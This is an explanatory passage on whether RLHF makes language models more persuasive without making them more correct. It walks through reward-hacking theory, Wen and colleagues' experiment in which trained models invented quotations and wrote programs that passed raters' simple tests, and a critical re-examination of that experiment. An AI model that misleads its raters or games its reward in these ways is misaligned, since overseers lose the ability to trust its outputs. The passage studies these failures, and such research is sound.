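The formula for yes-or-no traits also shows when training improves correctness. With "correct" as the trait, correctness rises on a question if the average weight of correct answers exceeds that of wrong answers. The model must also sometimes get the question right, because the factor p(1 − p) is zero if it never does. With weak optimisation, the first condition holds if raters approve correct answers more often on average than wrong ones. Raters can do this while making many mistakes, as they do in case A.

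A reward that matches quality on average can still be unreliable under stronger optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an example with three possible answers, in which the worst has the highest reward but a starting probability of only 2%. Because that answer is rare, higher reward still tends to mean higher quality among the starting model's answers. Optimisation then makes the worst answer more likely.

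In a more extreme variant of case A, half of the starting model's answers are again correct, and raters approve them with probability 0.8. Another 48% are ordinary errors, which raters approve with probability 0.3. The last 2% are errors so persuasive that raters approve them with probability 0.95.

| β | 0 (start) | 3 | 7 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval rate** | 56% | 72% | 80% | 84% | 92% |
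| **Correctness** | 50% | 78% | 87% | 72% | 22% |

At first, training mostly replaces ordinary errors with correct answers. Once few ordinary errors remain, it replaces correct answers with persuasive errors. OpenAI's summarisation project found a similar rise and fall in quality when it optimised too hard against a reward model, but its raters could see the decline. Here the raters' own judgment is at fault, so approval keeps rising, and new raters of the same kind would see steady progress. This can happen without the policy moving very far. At β = 30, its KL divergence from the starting model is about 2.7, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final policies in the summarisation project.

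Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound that shows how correlation and distance trade off. Let ρ be the correlation between the reward and correctness among the starting model's answers. For any ρ above zero,

(gain in correctness) / σ_c ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (gain in reward) / σ_r − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

where σ_c and σ_r are the standard deviations of correctness and reward before training. The term χ², the chi-squared divergence, is another measure of how far the policy has moved: the average of π/π_start over the new policy's answers, minus 1. It grows very quickly when a policy starts to favour answers that were once rare. If the right-hand side is positive, correctness must have risen.

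In case A, ρ is 0.74 and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 12 percentage points; the actual gain is 23. In case B, ρ is zero and the bound guarantees no gain. In the variant with persuasive errors, ρ is 0.93, so approval looks like an excellent measure before training. The bound guarantees that at least 81% of answers are correct at β = 7, but only 21% at β = 30.

A developer has to know ρ to use the bound, which requires the true verdict on at least a sample of answers. Laidlaw and colleagues also propose penalising the square root of χ² in training instead of the KL divergence. In a test on RLHF, a policy trained this way reached a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the usual penalty, 16.37 for the starting model and 9.16 for training without any penalty. The test used a larger reward model's scores as the true reward, so it doesn't show how the penalty would affect errors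 that people miss. Their definition of reward hacking is narrower than the usual one because it requires the trained policy to do worse than the starting model. It would exclude Case B, where approval rises but correctness does not.

How large a reward an error can earn also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of true quality and an error. If the error is independent of quality and light-tailed (extreme values are very rare), loosening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed (extreme values are less rare), some policies earn an enormous average reward while staying close to the starting model and being no better than it, because they occasionally produce an output whose reward contains a huge error.

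A reward with an upper limit rules this out, and an approval probability can't exceed 1. A reward model's scores have no such built-in limit, but Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models mostly looked light-tailed. They doubt that the errors are independent of quality, and raters' mistakes do depend on it, since only a wrong answer can be wrongly approved. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and find that when quality and error are both light-tailed, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the effect.

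A developer who knows which errors raters favour can correct for them. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops a trait from spreading: subtract (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every answer that has the trait. In case A, a deduction of just 0.033 would hold convincing errors at 20%. But the developer would need a way to detect these errors during training. A second model can detect agreement with a user's stated belief with some reliability. To detect errors that the raters can't recognise, it would need information that the raters lack.

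Lang and colleagues consider a related correction for raters who see only part of what happened. If the algorithm is given what raters believe when they see a particular log, it can sometimes infer what they want. In three of four small simulations, this led to the best policy where standard RLHF had failed, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the raters' choices were consistent with more than one account of what they wanted, and the policy continued to hide failures.

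Even if raters make no mistakes during training, the model may later face harder questions and give wrong answers that raters would approve. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) compares an honest system with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would reward. As long as the evaluator is always right, both give the same answers and earn the same reward, so training may produce either one. They differ only on questions the evaluator would get wrong, where the simulator gives the answer the evaluator would mistakenly approve.

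## Did RLHF make answers more convincing but no more correct?

In theory, training on approval can favour errors that raters miss. The best-known test of this with real models and real people is an experiment that Wen and colleagues presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They trained language models with RLHF on two tasks, paid people to judge outputs from before and after training, and compared the verdicts with answer keys. In all three of their set-ups, raters approved more outputs after training, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed.

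Wen and colleagues use the term U-Sophistry (U for "unintended") for a model becoming better at convincing people when it is wrong, without its developers intending it. Earlier research had mostly studied models that were made misleading on purpose, by telling them to deceive people, fine-tuning them on malicious behaviour or giving them rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues call this I-Sophistry (I for "intended"), and they wanted to know whether ordinary training would produce the same result. Both terms refer to the developers' intentions, so neither implies that the model has intentions of its own.

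### Two tasks with answer keys

The reading task uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. For each question, three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answer. QuALITY offers four choices, but Wen and colleagues kept only the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes, so guessing would be right half the time. The model has to pick one of the two and write an argument for it.

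The programming task uses APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. The model writes a Python program for each problem, and the program counts as correct only if it passes every test.

The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B on 531 examples of answers with arguments for the reading task, and DeepSeek's Deepseek-Coder-7B on 2,148 reference programs for the programming task. These fine-tuned models are the "before" models in every comparison. The team then trained them further with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on 8,525 reading questions and 2,165 programming problems.

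Both models have about seven billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones. Wen and colleagues also name the narrow choice of tasks as a limitation. They believe the result could carry over to open-ended questions and everyday software engineering, because raters have similar weaknesses there, but they did not test this.

### Three stand-ins for human approval

The team trained the reading model twice, with a different reward each time, and the programming model once.

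The first reading reward was specific to the task. It came from a model trained to predict whether a person would accept a given answer and argument. The training data came from an earlier experiment on QuALITY, which Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) describe in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They recruited 30 judges through Pareto, an annotation platform, and kept 21 after a test phase. The judges had no time limit but could not read the story. They had to work out the right answer from language models' arguments, using a tool that marked every quotation matching the story word for word.

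The second reward for the reading task was general, not designed for questions about stories. The team trained a reward model on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where visitors type in their own prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one.

The programming reward was the hand-made rule about the two simplest tests, which imitates the way people check programs but involves no human verdicts.

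The people whose judgments shaped the training rewards were therefore not the same group as the people who evaluated the results. For the task-specific reward, the judges in the study by Khan and colleagues had unlimited time but could not see the story, while the raters who evaluated the trained model had the story but only three minutes. Neither group could check an argument thoroughly against the text. Chatbot Arena's visitors are a third group of raters, whom Wen and colleagues describe as untrained, anonymous and often finished within about a minute.

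This makes the experiment a less direct test of same-pool evaluation than it may seem, but it also rules out that the reading model merely learned the quirks of the people whose judgments shaped its reward. If it had, it should not have gained much approval from different people on Upwork.

The format may also have mattered, because the Upwork raters heard only from a model defending the answer it had picked. Khan and colleagues compared this setup, which they call consultancy, with a debate between two models defending opposite answers. Their human judges were right 78% of the time with a consultant and 88% with a debate. When the researchers had a consultant generate several arguments and kept the most persuasive, a language-model judge became less accurate. Doing the same in debates made the judge more accurate, because being persuasive helped debaters more when they were defending the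 right answer.

### How the raters worked

Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and 20 programmers and gave each ten practice items. They dismissed readers with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed blindly with the model's arguments, and programmers who tested carelessly or seemed to have submitted ChatGPT's work. This left 35 readers and ten programmers for the main study. The selection should have made the group harder to fool, but it relied on an answer key that most developers wouldn't have. The team did not vary the raters' ability or the time limit, which they list as a limitation because more or less capable raters might have reacted differently.

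The raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The team assigned questions at random and never gave a rater the same question twice, because the rater might do better on the second attempt. Different people therefore judged the two models' outputs for each question.

The programmers' pay depended on how confident they said they were:

| Verdict | Pay |
|---|---|
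| Right, 100% confident | $9 |
| Right, 75% confident | $4 |
| Unsure | $2 |
| Wrong, 75% confident | $2 |
| Wrong, 100% confident | $1 |

A rater with probability p of being right can expect to earn 1 + 8p dollars for claiming full confidence and 2 + 2p dollars for claiming 75%. Claiming full confidence pays more whenever p is above one sixth, so it is always the better choice for a rater who thinks one verdict is more likely than the other. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage raters from answering "unsure", and they warn against treating the confidence levels as real probabilities. The scheme also pushed raters who leaned only slightly toward a verdict to commit to it, which people evaluating a commercial model may have less reason to do.

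The sample contained 250 questions from each dataset. On 200 of them, the models before and after RLHF were either both right or both wrong, and the team balanced these two groups. On the other 50, only one model was right. The team then weighted the verdicts so that the figures for approval, correctness and rater error would reflect the normal mix of questions.

### What changed after training

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
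|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in approval rate** | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| **Rater error rate** | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| **False positive rate** (questions both models got wrong) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The abstract's figures for the rise in false positives, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are in percentage points. In relative terms, raters became about 60% more likely to accept a wrong answer in both cases.

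The critical re-examination *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward, from about 52% to about 50%. Neither version of the model did noticeably better than guessing. The re-examination also found that the training code withheld most of each passage from the policy and all of it from the reward models. This resembles the earlier made-up case of a model that cannot know the answer and can only learn to argue more smoothly.

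The published rates also reveal where the additional approvals went. The approval rate plus the rater error rate counts each wrong but approved answer twice and each correct answer once. Subtracting correctness and halving the result gives

wrong and approved, as a share of all answers = (approval rate + rater error rate − correctness) / 2

For the Chatbot Arena reward, the share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points. Total approval rose by 9.4 points, so correct answers account for only 0.1 points of the increase. If raters had become more willing to approve anything, approval of correct answers would have risen as well.

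Wen and colleagues say only that correctness "barely" increased in the other two set-ups. If it had stayed exactly level, the share of wrong and approved programs would have risen by about 14 points, again the whole of the increase in approval. With the task-specific reading reward, wrong and approved answers would have risen by about 11 points while correct and approved answers fell by about 5. Raters in that set-up accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones, and more persuasive errors would explain only the first change. (Each point by which correctness actually rose would take half a point off these increases.)

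Raters on the reading task were wrong a little over 40% of the time before the model's RLHF training. After training with the task-specific reward, they were wrong more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. These error rates are high partly because "unsure" counts as a rejection, and so as an error whenever the answer was correct.

The experiment is better evidence that raters accepted more of the wrong answers than that they approved more answers overall. The paper reports 150 hours of human work, which at three minutes per reading answer and about nine per program is enough for little more than one verdict per output. With 250 verdicts on each model, chance alone could easily move an approval rate by 8 or 9 points in either direction. That is enough to explain the 6.0-point rise in approval and most of the 9.4-point rise, but far less than the 14.3-point rise. The false positive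 rates are based on only about 100 questions each, which gives a wider margin of roughly 13 points, but all three increases exceed it.

The table allows a small check on this noise. Both reading columns start from the same model, but their starting false positive rates differ (41.0% and 46.7%), at least partly because each calculation uses a different set of questions.

### Why count only questions that both models got wrong?

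The false positive rate over all wrong answers can rise just because training removes the easy mistakes, as in case A. Wen and colleagues kept the questions the same by comparing the two models only on questions that both got wrong.

This works especially well for the reading task. Each question has two choices, so when both models are wrong, they have picked the same wrong answer. Only their arguments differ, so a higher false positive rate means that raters found the new arguments for that answer more convincing.

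The comparison doesn't control for how wrong the programs are. In one published example, the share of the benchmark's tests that the program passed rose from 0% before training to 26.8% after. In another, it rose from 34.2% to 44.7%. Raters who approved the later programs were mistaken, but those programs were also better than the earlier ones. In two other examples, the share fell from about 58% to 26.8% in one and 32.6% in the other, and raters rejected the better program and approved the worse one. The paper doesn't report the average pass rate of wrong programs before and after training, so it's unclear which pattern was typical.

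The restriction also leaves out every question that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards. These new errors may be the most harmful kind for a user. They do count towards the overall rater error rate.

### Were the raters the problem?

A few easily misled raters could have produced the result, so Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two models. Error rates were higher after training for 71% of raters with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the Chatbot Arena reward, and 90% (nine out of ten) in programming. Paired t-tests, which calculate how likely differences at least this large would be if training had no effect on raters' errors, gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049 respectively. The last is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, which is not surprising with ten raters.

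These tests make it unlikely that a few unusual raters explain the reading results. They don't measure variation between training runs, because every rater judged outputs of the same trained model. Another run with the same reward might have produced a model that was more misleading, or less.

The programming raters seem to have tried at least as hard on outputs from the trained model as on those from the model before training. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, compared with 540 seconds for the earlier one, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. The raters on the reading task used the full three minutes for both models. This is weaker evidence, because a rater who needed more time for the trained model's arguments couldn't have taken it.

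Evaluators were also more confident in their errors after RLHF. Readers were fully confident in more wrong answers. Programmers mostly moved towards 75% confidence, although their pay favoured claiming 100%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the programmers knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. They also note that they asked evaluators only whether the output was right, and that evaluators who gave more detailed feedback might be harder to mislead.

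### A reading question

One passage is about open access (OA), the practice of making research free to read. The question is how "hybrid" OA journals differ from full ones. The correct answer is that hybrid journals make some articles free and charge readers for others. The wrong answer is that hybrid journals use "green" practices and full OA journals use "gold" ones. Gold usually means that the journal itself makes the article free, while green means that the author puts a copy in a public archive.

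Both models chose the wrong answer. Before training, the model argued that hybrid journals mix gold and green, and added that some of their articles are still behind a paywall, which is the correct answer. The rater rejected the argument, pointing out that if hybrid journals use both practices, this can't be what sets them apart.

After training, the model produced a tidier argument, in which hybrid journals employ green practices because they let authors pay to make an article free, and full OA journals employ gold practices because they only let authors pay to make an article free. The paywall was no longer part of the argument. The rater accepted it with 75% confidence because "the logic seems reasonable", but would have liked definitions of green and gold.

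The same fact, that authors pay, is given as a reason for "green" in one sentence and for "gold" in the next. A careful reader could notice this without reading the passage. But the rater had three minutes, and the words "since" and "so" made the argument look like a proof.

Wen and colleagues also report that, in the reading task, the model often undermined its own case before training, for example by describing robots as programmed to be kind to people and then concluding that they were neutral. After training, it stuck to one side. The model invented quotations or took real ones out of context both before and after training, but raters found its evidence more convincing after training. The Upwork raters had to search the passage themselves to check quotations, whereas the judges in the study by Khan and colleagues had a tool to expose invented ones.

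These patterns come from the team's reading of arguments and raters' comments, and the paper doesn't count how often each occurred.

### A program that passed every test its rater wrote

In one programming problem, people queue for cinema tickets that cost 25 rubles. Each has a single bill of 25, 50 or 100 rubles, and the clerk starts with no money. The program has to print YES if the clerk can give everyone change in the order they queue, and NO otherwise.

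A customer who pays with a 100-ruble bill is owed 75 rubles, either as a 50 and a 25 or as three 25s, so a correct program has to track both kinds of bill. The trained model's program counts only the 25s. When a customer pays with a 100, it subtracts one 25 from the count and never checks whether the clerk has a 50 to go with it.

The program passed all five tests the rater wrote, but it fails on a queue of two people who pay with a 25 and then a 100. It prints YES, although the clerk has only 25 rubles and owes 75 in change. It also prints NO for the queue 25, 25, 50, 25, 100, although the clerk can give the last customer a 50 and a 25.

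The program from before training was also wrong, because it looked for change only in the previous two customers' bills. The rater quickly rejected it because of a line that reads the list at positions i−1 and i−2, which seems to run off the start of the list for the first customers. Wen and colleagues agree that this would cause an error. But in Python a negative position counts from the end of the list, so the line would not crash. The rater rejected a wrong program for a mistaken reason. A lower false positive rate before training may therefore partly reflect how suspicious the programs looked, not just how well the raters understood them.

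Wen and colleagues report that incorrect programs the model wrote before training typically failed the first test a rater wrote, whereas those it wrote after training could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. They suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit people's tests. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the model to have learned anything about raters, also fits. Training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, and raters also tend to write simple tests, so programs that handle easy cases will pass both.

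The trained model's programs were also harder to read. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions, the small named pieces programmers usually divide their work into, and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. Raters who can't follow a program have to rely on running tests, which training had taught the model to pass.

### Training on correctness instead

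Reinforcement learning might make errors more persuasive whatever the reward. To check this, Wen and colleagues trained more models on the true measure, R*. The reading model earned a reward only if its answer was correct, and the programming model only if its program passed every test. Raters then judged these models' outputs on 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose on both tasks. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than with the original rewards. These results make it unlikely that a bug in the reinforcement learning code had kept the models from improving, and they suggest that the reward caused the misleading answers.

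The comparison is cleaner for programming, where the raters became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better. In the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so nothing in the training encouraged a better argument. The arguments stayed unconvincing even for correct answers, and many raters chose "unsure", so the low false positive rate doesn't mean that raters had become better at spotting wrong answers.

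A developer who saw only approval rates would have drawn the wrong conclusion from these runs. Approval rose more with rewards that imitated human judgment than with the true reward, but only the true reward clearly raised correctness. Wen and colleagues point out that reading some outputs might not have helped, because persuasive errors can mislead developers too.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that needs no human verdicts on the outputs. This detector, called a probe, is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations while the model processes a text. Other researchers had used one to find faulty code from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write such code when a trigger appears in the prompt. That probe scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Wen and colleagues trained a somewhat more powerful version and searched for its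 best settings. It still worked well on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on their own programming model.

They conclude that detectors built for intended deception may not work on unintended deception. One possible reason is that a sleeper agent has learned to switch between good and bad code, which may leave a trace in its activations, whereas a model that has only learned to write programs that pass simple tests may have no internal sign that a particular program is wrong.

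## Does that result hold when the training setup is corrected?

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll originally wanted to test whether the same effect appears when a language model supplies the feedback, so they ran the code that Wen and colleagues had released. The trained models behaved oddly, and they found that the code withheld most of the relevant text during training. In a re-examination published in ICLR Blogposts in 2026, they report that accuracy on the reading task rose by more than 20 points after they restored the text and made some other changes.

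They consider it clearly true in theory that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people, and they say this has happened in products that learned from users' reactions. But they doubt that this experiment shows how much it happens in ordinary RLHF with paid annotators.

### What the models could see

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward and at first reproduced the original result, with the reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The released model from before RLHF was similarly skewed, which the paper's authors had not known. It answered B to 88.5% of questions.

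If the correct answers split evenly between A and B, a model that always answers B is right half the time, regardless of its reading comprehension. The flat correctness in this setting is therefore weak evidence about whether RLHF helps a model find right answers, because the model was hardly choosing between A and B.

A likely explanation is that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, although the passages average about 5,000. Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so an average passage would not have fit, but the code used less than an eighth of that limit. Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000 tokens, had come out a couple of months before the paper.

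To find out how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o each story in full and in its cut form, and asked whether the cut version still settled the question. The cut version failed to do so for about 86–88% of questions. GPT-4o was a competent judge, since it found the right answer from the full story more than 90% of the time. But the test was strict, because the cut version had to let a reader "unambiguously" reach the answer, and a passage can give a useful hint without doing that.

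These figures put a rough ceiling on the model's accuracy. If it answered the remaining 13% of questions correctly and guessed on the rest, it would be right 13 + 87/2 = 56.5% of the time. It started at about 52%, so even perfect training would have added only four or five percentage points.

The reward models were given even less information. Their input included the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. Without the story, an invented quotation can't be distinguished from a real one, so the reward did not favour real ones. Training could still favour arguments that sounded good, much as in the earlier hypothetical example of a model that cannot determine the answer.

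Chandna and colleagues write that the paper by Wen and colleagues mentions none of this, which is nearly right. The paper doesn't mention that the code cut the stories. A table in its appendix does list the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, even though the code gave the policy the beginning of the passage. A reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

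### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then changed several things at once:

- Both the policy and the reward model received the full story.
- Llama-3.1-8B replaced Llama-2-7B, which could not hold the longer text.
- The policy reasoned first and answered afterwards. The original model had to name its answer before defending it.
- The reward model got a new prompt, which told it to decide whether the answer was correct. The prompt also described a checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified.

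Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model now used both letters fairly evenly. (The training curve for this setup runs from 36% to 70%. Early in training, some responses hit the length limit before they reached an answer, so part of the movement in that curve reflects the model learning the format.)

This is good evidence against the broad reading of the original result, that RLHF leaves correctness unchanged. On this task, the same algorithm, with a reward model trained on the same kind of human preferences, can raise correctness a great deal when the models have the text they need.

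But the correction did more than repair a fault. A reward model given the whole story and information about which quotations are real is better informed than a person who has three minutes and must search for quotations by hand. The changes brought R-train, the score used in training, closer to R*, the truth, but they may not have brought it closer to R-human, the verdict of a hurried person. The run shows what happens when a well-informed judge supplies the reward, whereas the concern about approval training is that the judges are poorly informed.

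### Putting the fault back

The corrected run changed the model and the prompts as well as the text, so any of these changes could have caused the improvement. Chandna and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a setup to see what it contributed. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts, but cut the stories for the policy again and hid them from the reward model.

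| | Story cut for policy, hidden from reward model | Full story for both |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2, answer first** | Reward rose, accuracy fell slightly | Not run |
| **Llama 3.1, reasoning first** | Accuracy stayed close to chance, no reward hacking | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |

The bottom row supports one of their conclusions well. With the model and prompts held fixed, the full story raised accuracy from near chance to 72%.

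The evidence doesn't support the summary's claim that the reward hacking in the original setup was due "entirely" to the missing text. If it were, removing the text again should have brought the reward hacking back, and it didn't. With the newer model and prompts, the missing text was not enough to cause reward hacking. It may have been a necessary part of the cause with the older model and prompts, but showing that would require testing them with the full text, and most of these stories don't fit in Llama 2's context window.

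Elsewhere in the post, Chandna and colleagues conclude more carefully that either the newer model or the modest changes to the prompts made the effect disappear, and that the original result is fragile either way. They didn't have the computing budget to find out which, since each run took eight A100 graphics processors about three days and they could do only one at a time. They also don't report any spread across repeated runs.

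The effect can also occur when no text is missing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that reward rose and accuracy fell under a language-model judge that saw every maths question in full.

### Two definitions of the effect

The two sides disagree partly because they use different criteria. Chandna and colleagues say reward hacking has occurred if the training reward rises while accuracy falls. For U-Sophistry, Wen and colleagues expected approval to rise out of proportion to correctness, and raters to make more errors and give more false positives. All of these can happen without correctness falling.

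In the original run with the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while in the ablation it stayed close to chance. On the narrower definition, the original run counts as reward hacking and the ablation doesn't, even though their accuracies may have differed by only a few points. If the reward also rose in the ablation, that run would look much like the original on the broader definition, since its score would have risen without a matching gain in correctness.

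Even the corrected run leaves the broader question open, because nobody showed its answers to human raters. Its share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%. If, hypothetically, the raters' false positive rate (the share of wrong answers they approved) rose from 45% to 75%, wrong answers that people accepted would go from 23% of all answers to 21%. Users would be misled slightly less often overall, but the remaining errors would be much harder to catch. Under the narrower definition, this run counts as free of reward hacking.

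Chandna and colleagues answer that a model must exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, so preventing the first should prevent the second. This holds if "exploit" means gaining reward from persuasive errors, but not if it means that accuracy falls, since a model can learn to be right more often and also to sound better when it is wrong.

### The programming task

The code also limited the programming task to 384 tokens for the problem and 384 for the program. The first limit cut off the end of some problems. Chandna and colleagues put the share at about 35% in their summary and roughly 30% in their detailed account. They suggest that the limit on programs may have encouraged dense code, which is harder to read. That would be another explanation for the tangled programs that misled the raters.

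These limits matter less than the missing stories. The model saw about two thirds of the problems in full. The reward came from running each program on the two simplest tests, so it did not depend on a judge who lacked the evidence. The paper openly describes this weak reward, and the experiment was designed to study its weakness. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect here.

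When Wen and colleagues trained models on the full test suite, correctness improved and false positives rose much less. The paper doesn't specify whether those runs used the same length limits, though it seems likely. If so, short inputs and outputs alone cannot explain the misleading programs.

The same check is less informative about the reading task, because a learning algorithm can work perfectly and still have too little text to learn from.

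### The authors' reply

The researchers replied to the critique in writing, but the two sides did not reach agreement. The researchers don't regard the limits of their setup as mistakes. They say that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, even if the leading laboratories have it. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They also hold that intention is a matter of degree, and they still call the result unintended because they never prompted a model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception as such.

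Software documentation offers some support for the point about truncation. Wen and colleagues used the trlX library, and CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X* explains that the software truncates any prompt longer than a user-set limit. One of its examples sets the limit to 2,048 tokens, and a tip for saving memory starts at 128. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists a default prompt limit of 512 tokens for one trainer. A team that accepts such a default could train on truncated prompts without noticing.

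Other software guards against this. By default, an overlong prompt stops verl with an error, according to its *Config Explanation*. TRL later removed its prompt limit, and users are now told to filter or shorten long prompts themselves. More importantly, cutting an occasional long prompt is very different from choosing a limit that removes the answer from seven questions in eight. If some companies do train this way, the experiment is a useful warning, but they could fix the problem with longer inputs, without better raters.

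The second defence fits the reward model's training data better than it fits the raters. The judges in the study by Khan and colleagues did work without the story, but they had a quotation checker and the reward model had nothing like it. The Upwork raters could look up a quotation or two in the passage. Even a judge who can check only a little gives a model some incentive to be accurate, because any claim might be checked. The defence also covers only the task-specific reward, and doesn't explain why the Chatbot Arena reward model had to judge arguments about a story it never saw.

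The authors have the stronger argument about intention, if the word keeps its ordinary meaning, because nobody set out to build a misleading model and a bug is unintended almost by definition. But an accidental result can still be unrepresentative of standard training. The paper goes beyond denying intent and claims that U-Sophistry "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". In their reply, the authors instead describe the work as a model organism, a system that researchers build with a known flaw to study its effects. Such work can show that flawed supervision produces misleading models, but not how often standard training does.

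### What each setting still supports

The re-examination was a rerun of one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. The missing text may explain why the models learned to persuade, but in the original study, people who had the passage accepted more wrong answers after training.

| Setting | What the critics did | What the evidence still supports |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading, Chatbot Arena reward** | Reran the training, with and without full stories | A model that lacks the text, and whose reward can't check facts, can become more convincing to people. It does not show that RLHF fails to raise correctness when the text is there. |
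| **Reading, task-specific reward** | Read the code | The same, though nobody has tested a corrected version. This reward model never saw the stories in its own training either. |
| **Programming** | Read the code and measured the limits | Rewarding programs for passing a few easy tests can produce wrong programs that people approve more often. The size of the effect is uncertain. |

The programming result survives best, though it rests on only ten raters and a hand-made reward.

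None of the three settings shows that ordinary RLHF makes a well-informed model better at misleading the people who rate it, which is what most readers took from the paper. The re-examination doesn't show the opposite either.

### A replication that could decide the matter

The most useful new experiment would give the policy everything it needs and confine the weakness to the raters, in line with the theory. Researchers would first collect verdicts from people given the passage and three minutes, but no quotation checker. They would then train a reward model to predict those verdicts. This reward model could read the full story, but it would learn to approve what hurried people approve. The task-specific reward model was trained on 8,525 verdicts. Collecting that many new verdicts would cost about $20,000 at the rates Wen and colleagues paid their readers, assuming a similar share of errors.

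The ablation changed two things at once, and a replication should vary them separately. The policy and the reward model could each be given either the full or the cut story, which makes four conditions. A fifth condition would reward correct answers directly, to show how much the model can learn. All five should use the same model and prompts. Three runs of each would show how much the outcome varies by chance. At the pace Chandna and colleagues report, the 15 runs would take about 8,600 processor-hours. A smaller experiment with passages short enough for Llama 2 could fill the empty cell in the earlier table.

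New raters, working under the same conditions as those whose judgments were used for training, would then judge answers from before and after training. The main measure should again be the false positive rate on questions that the model got wrong both times. The study would need about 390 such questions in each comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 55%. Wen and colleagues had about 100. If accuracy rises as much as it did in the corrected run, finding 390 would take between 1,400 and 2,700 questions, though researchers could identify them with the answer key alone, without human raters. Raters would also need to see many correct answers, or they would soon learn to reject everything.

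The possible outcomes point in different directions:

- If false positives rise even when both models have the full story, Wen and colleagues are right about the central claim, whether or not correctness rises too.
- If they rise only when the reward model lacks the story, the critics are right that the original effect came from an unrealistic judge.
- If they rise only when the policy lacks the story, models learn to bluff about things they cannot know. That would still matter in practice, since users ask such questions all the time.
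- If they don't rise anywhere, the effect probably depended on the older model or its prompts.

For programming, researchers could start without retraining. Wen (2024) released the trained model in *MisleadLM-code*, and the critics were able to download the version from before RLHF. New raters could judge both models' programs, using only problems that fit within 384 tokens. If the gap in false positives shrank sharply, truncated problems would be the likely reason. If the gap remained, the token limits might still have shaped the model's habits during training. Ruling that out would require retraining with room for every problem and reference solution, while keeping the reward for passing the two simplest tests.

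## Which errors do ordinary raters miss?

Both sides in the dispute over Wen and colleagues' experiment accept that people sometimes approve wrong answers. Researchers can measure how often this happens without training a model, by showing people outputs with known errors and counting how many errors they catch.

Raters may miss an error because they lack the time to check the answer, the knowledge to judge it, or access to the evidence. The answer's style may also persuade them. Few studies separate these causes cleanly, partly because the causes overlap. For example, a rater who doesn't know a fact could often look it up with more time.

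### Factual errors in confident prose

For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo recruited two separate groups of crowdworkers through Prolific, a site for paid research studies. One group scored outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The other marked whether each output contained any of ten kinds of error. The 900 outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by language models.

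The researchers then calculated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. False statements and misreadings of the prompt lowered it much less. The effect of false statements may look small partly because the calculation included only those that crowdworkers had noticed.

A second experiment suggests that crowdworkers noticed few errors. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write in a particular style, such as "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and unsure tone. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples themselves.

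| Hidden instruction | Outputs with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| **Cautious** | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| **Assertive** | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| **Simple language** | 5.1% | 25.0% |
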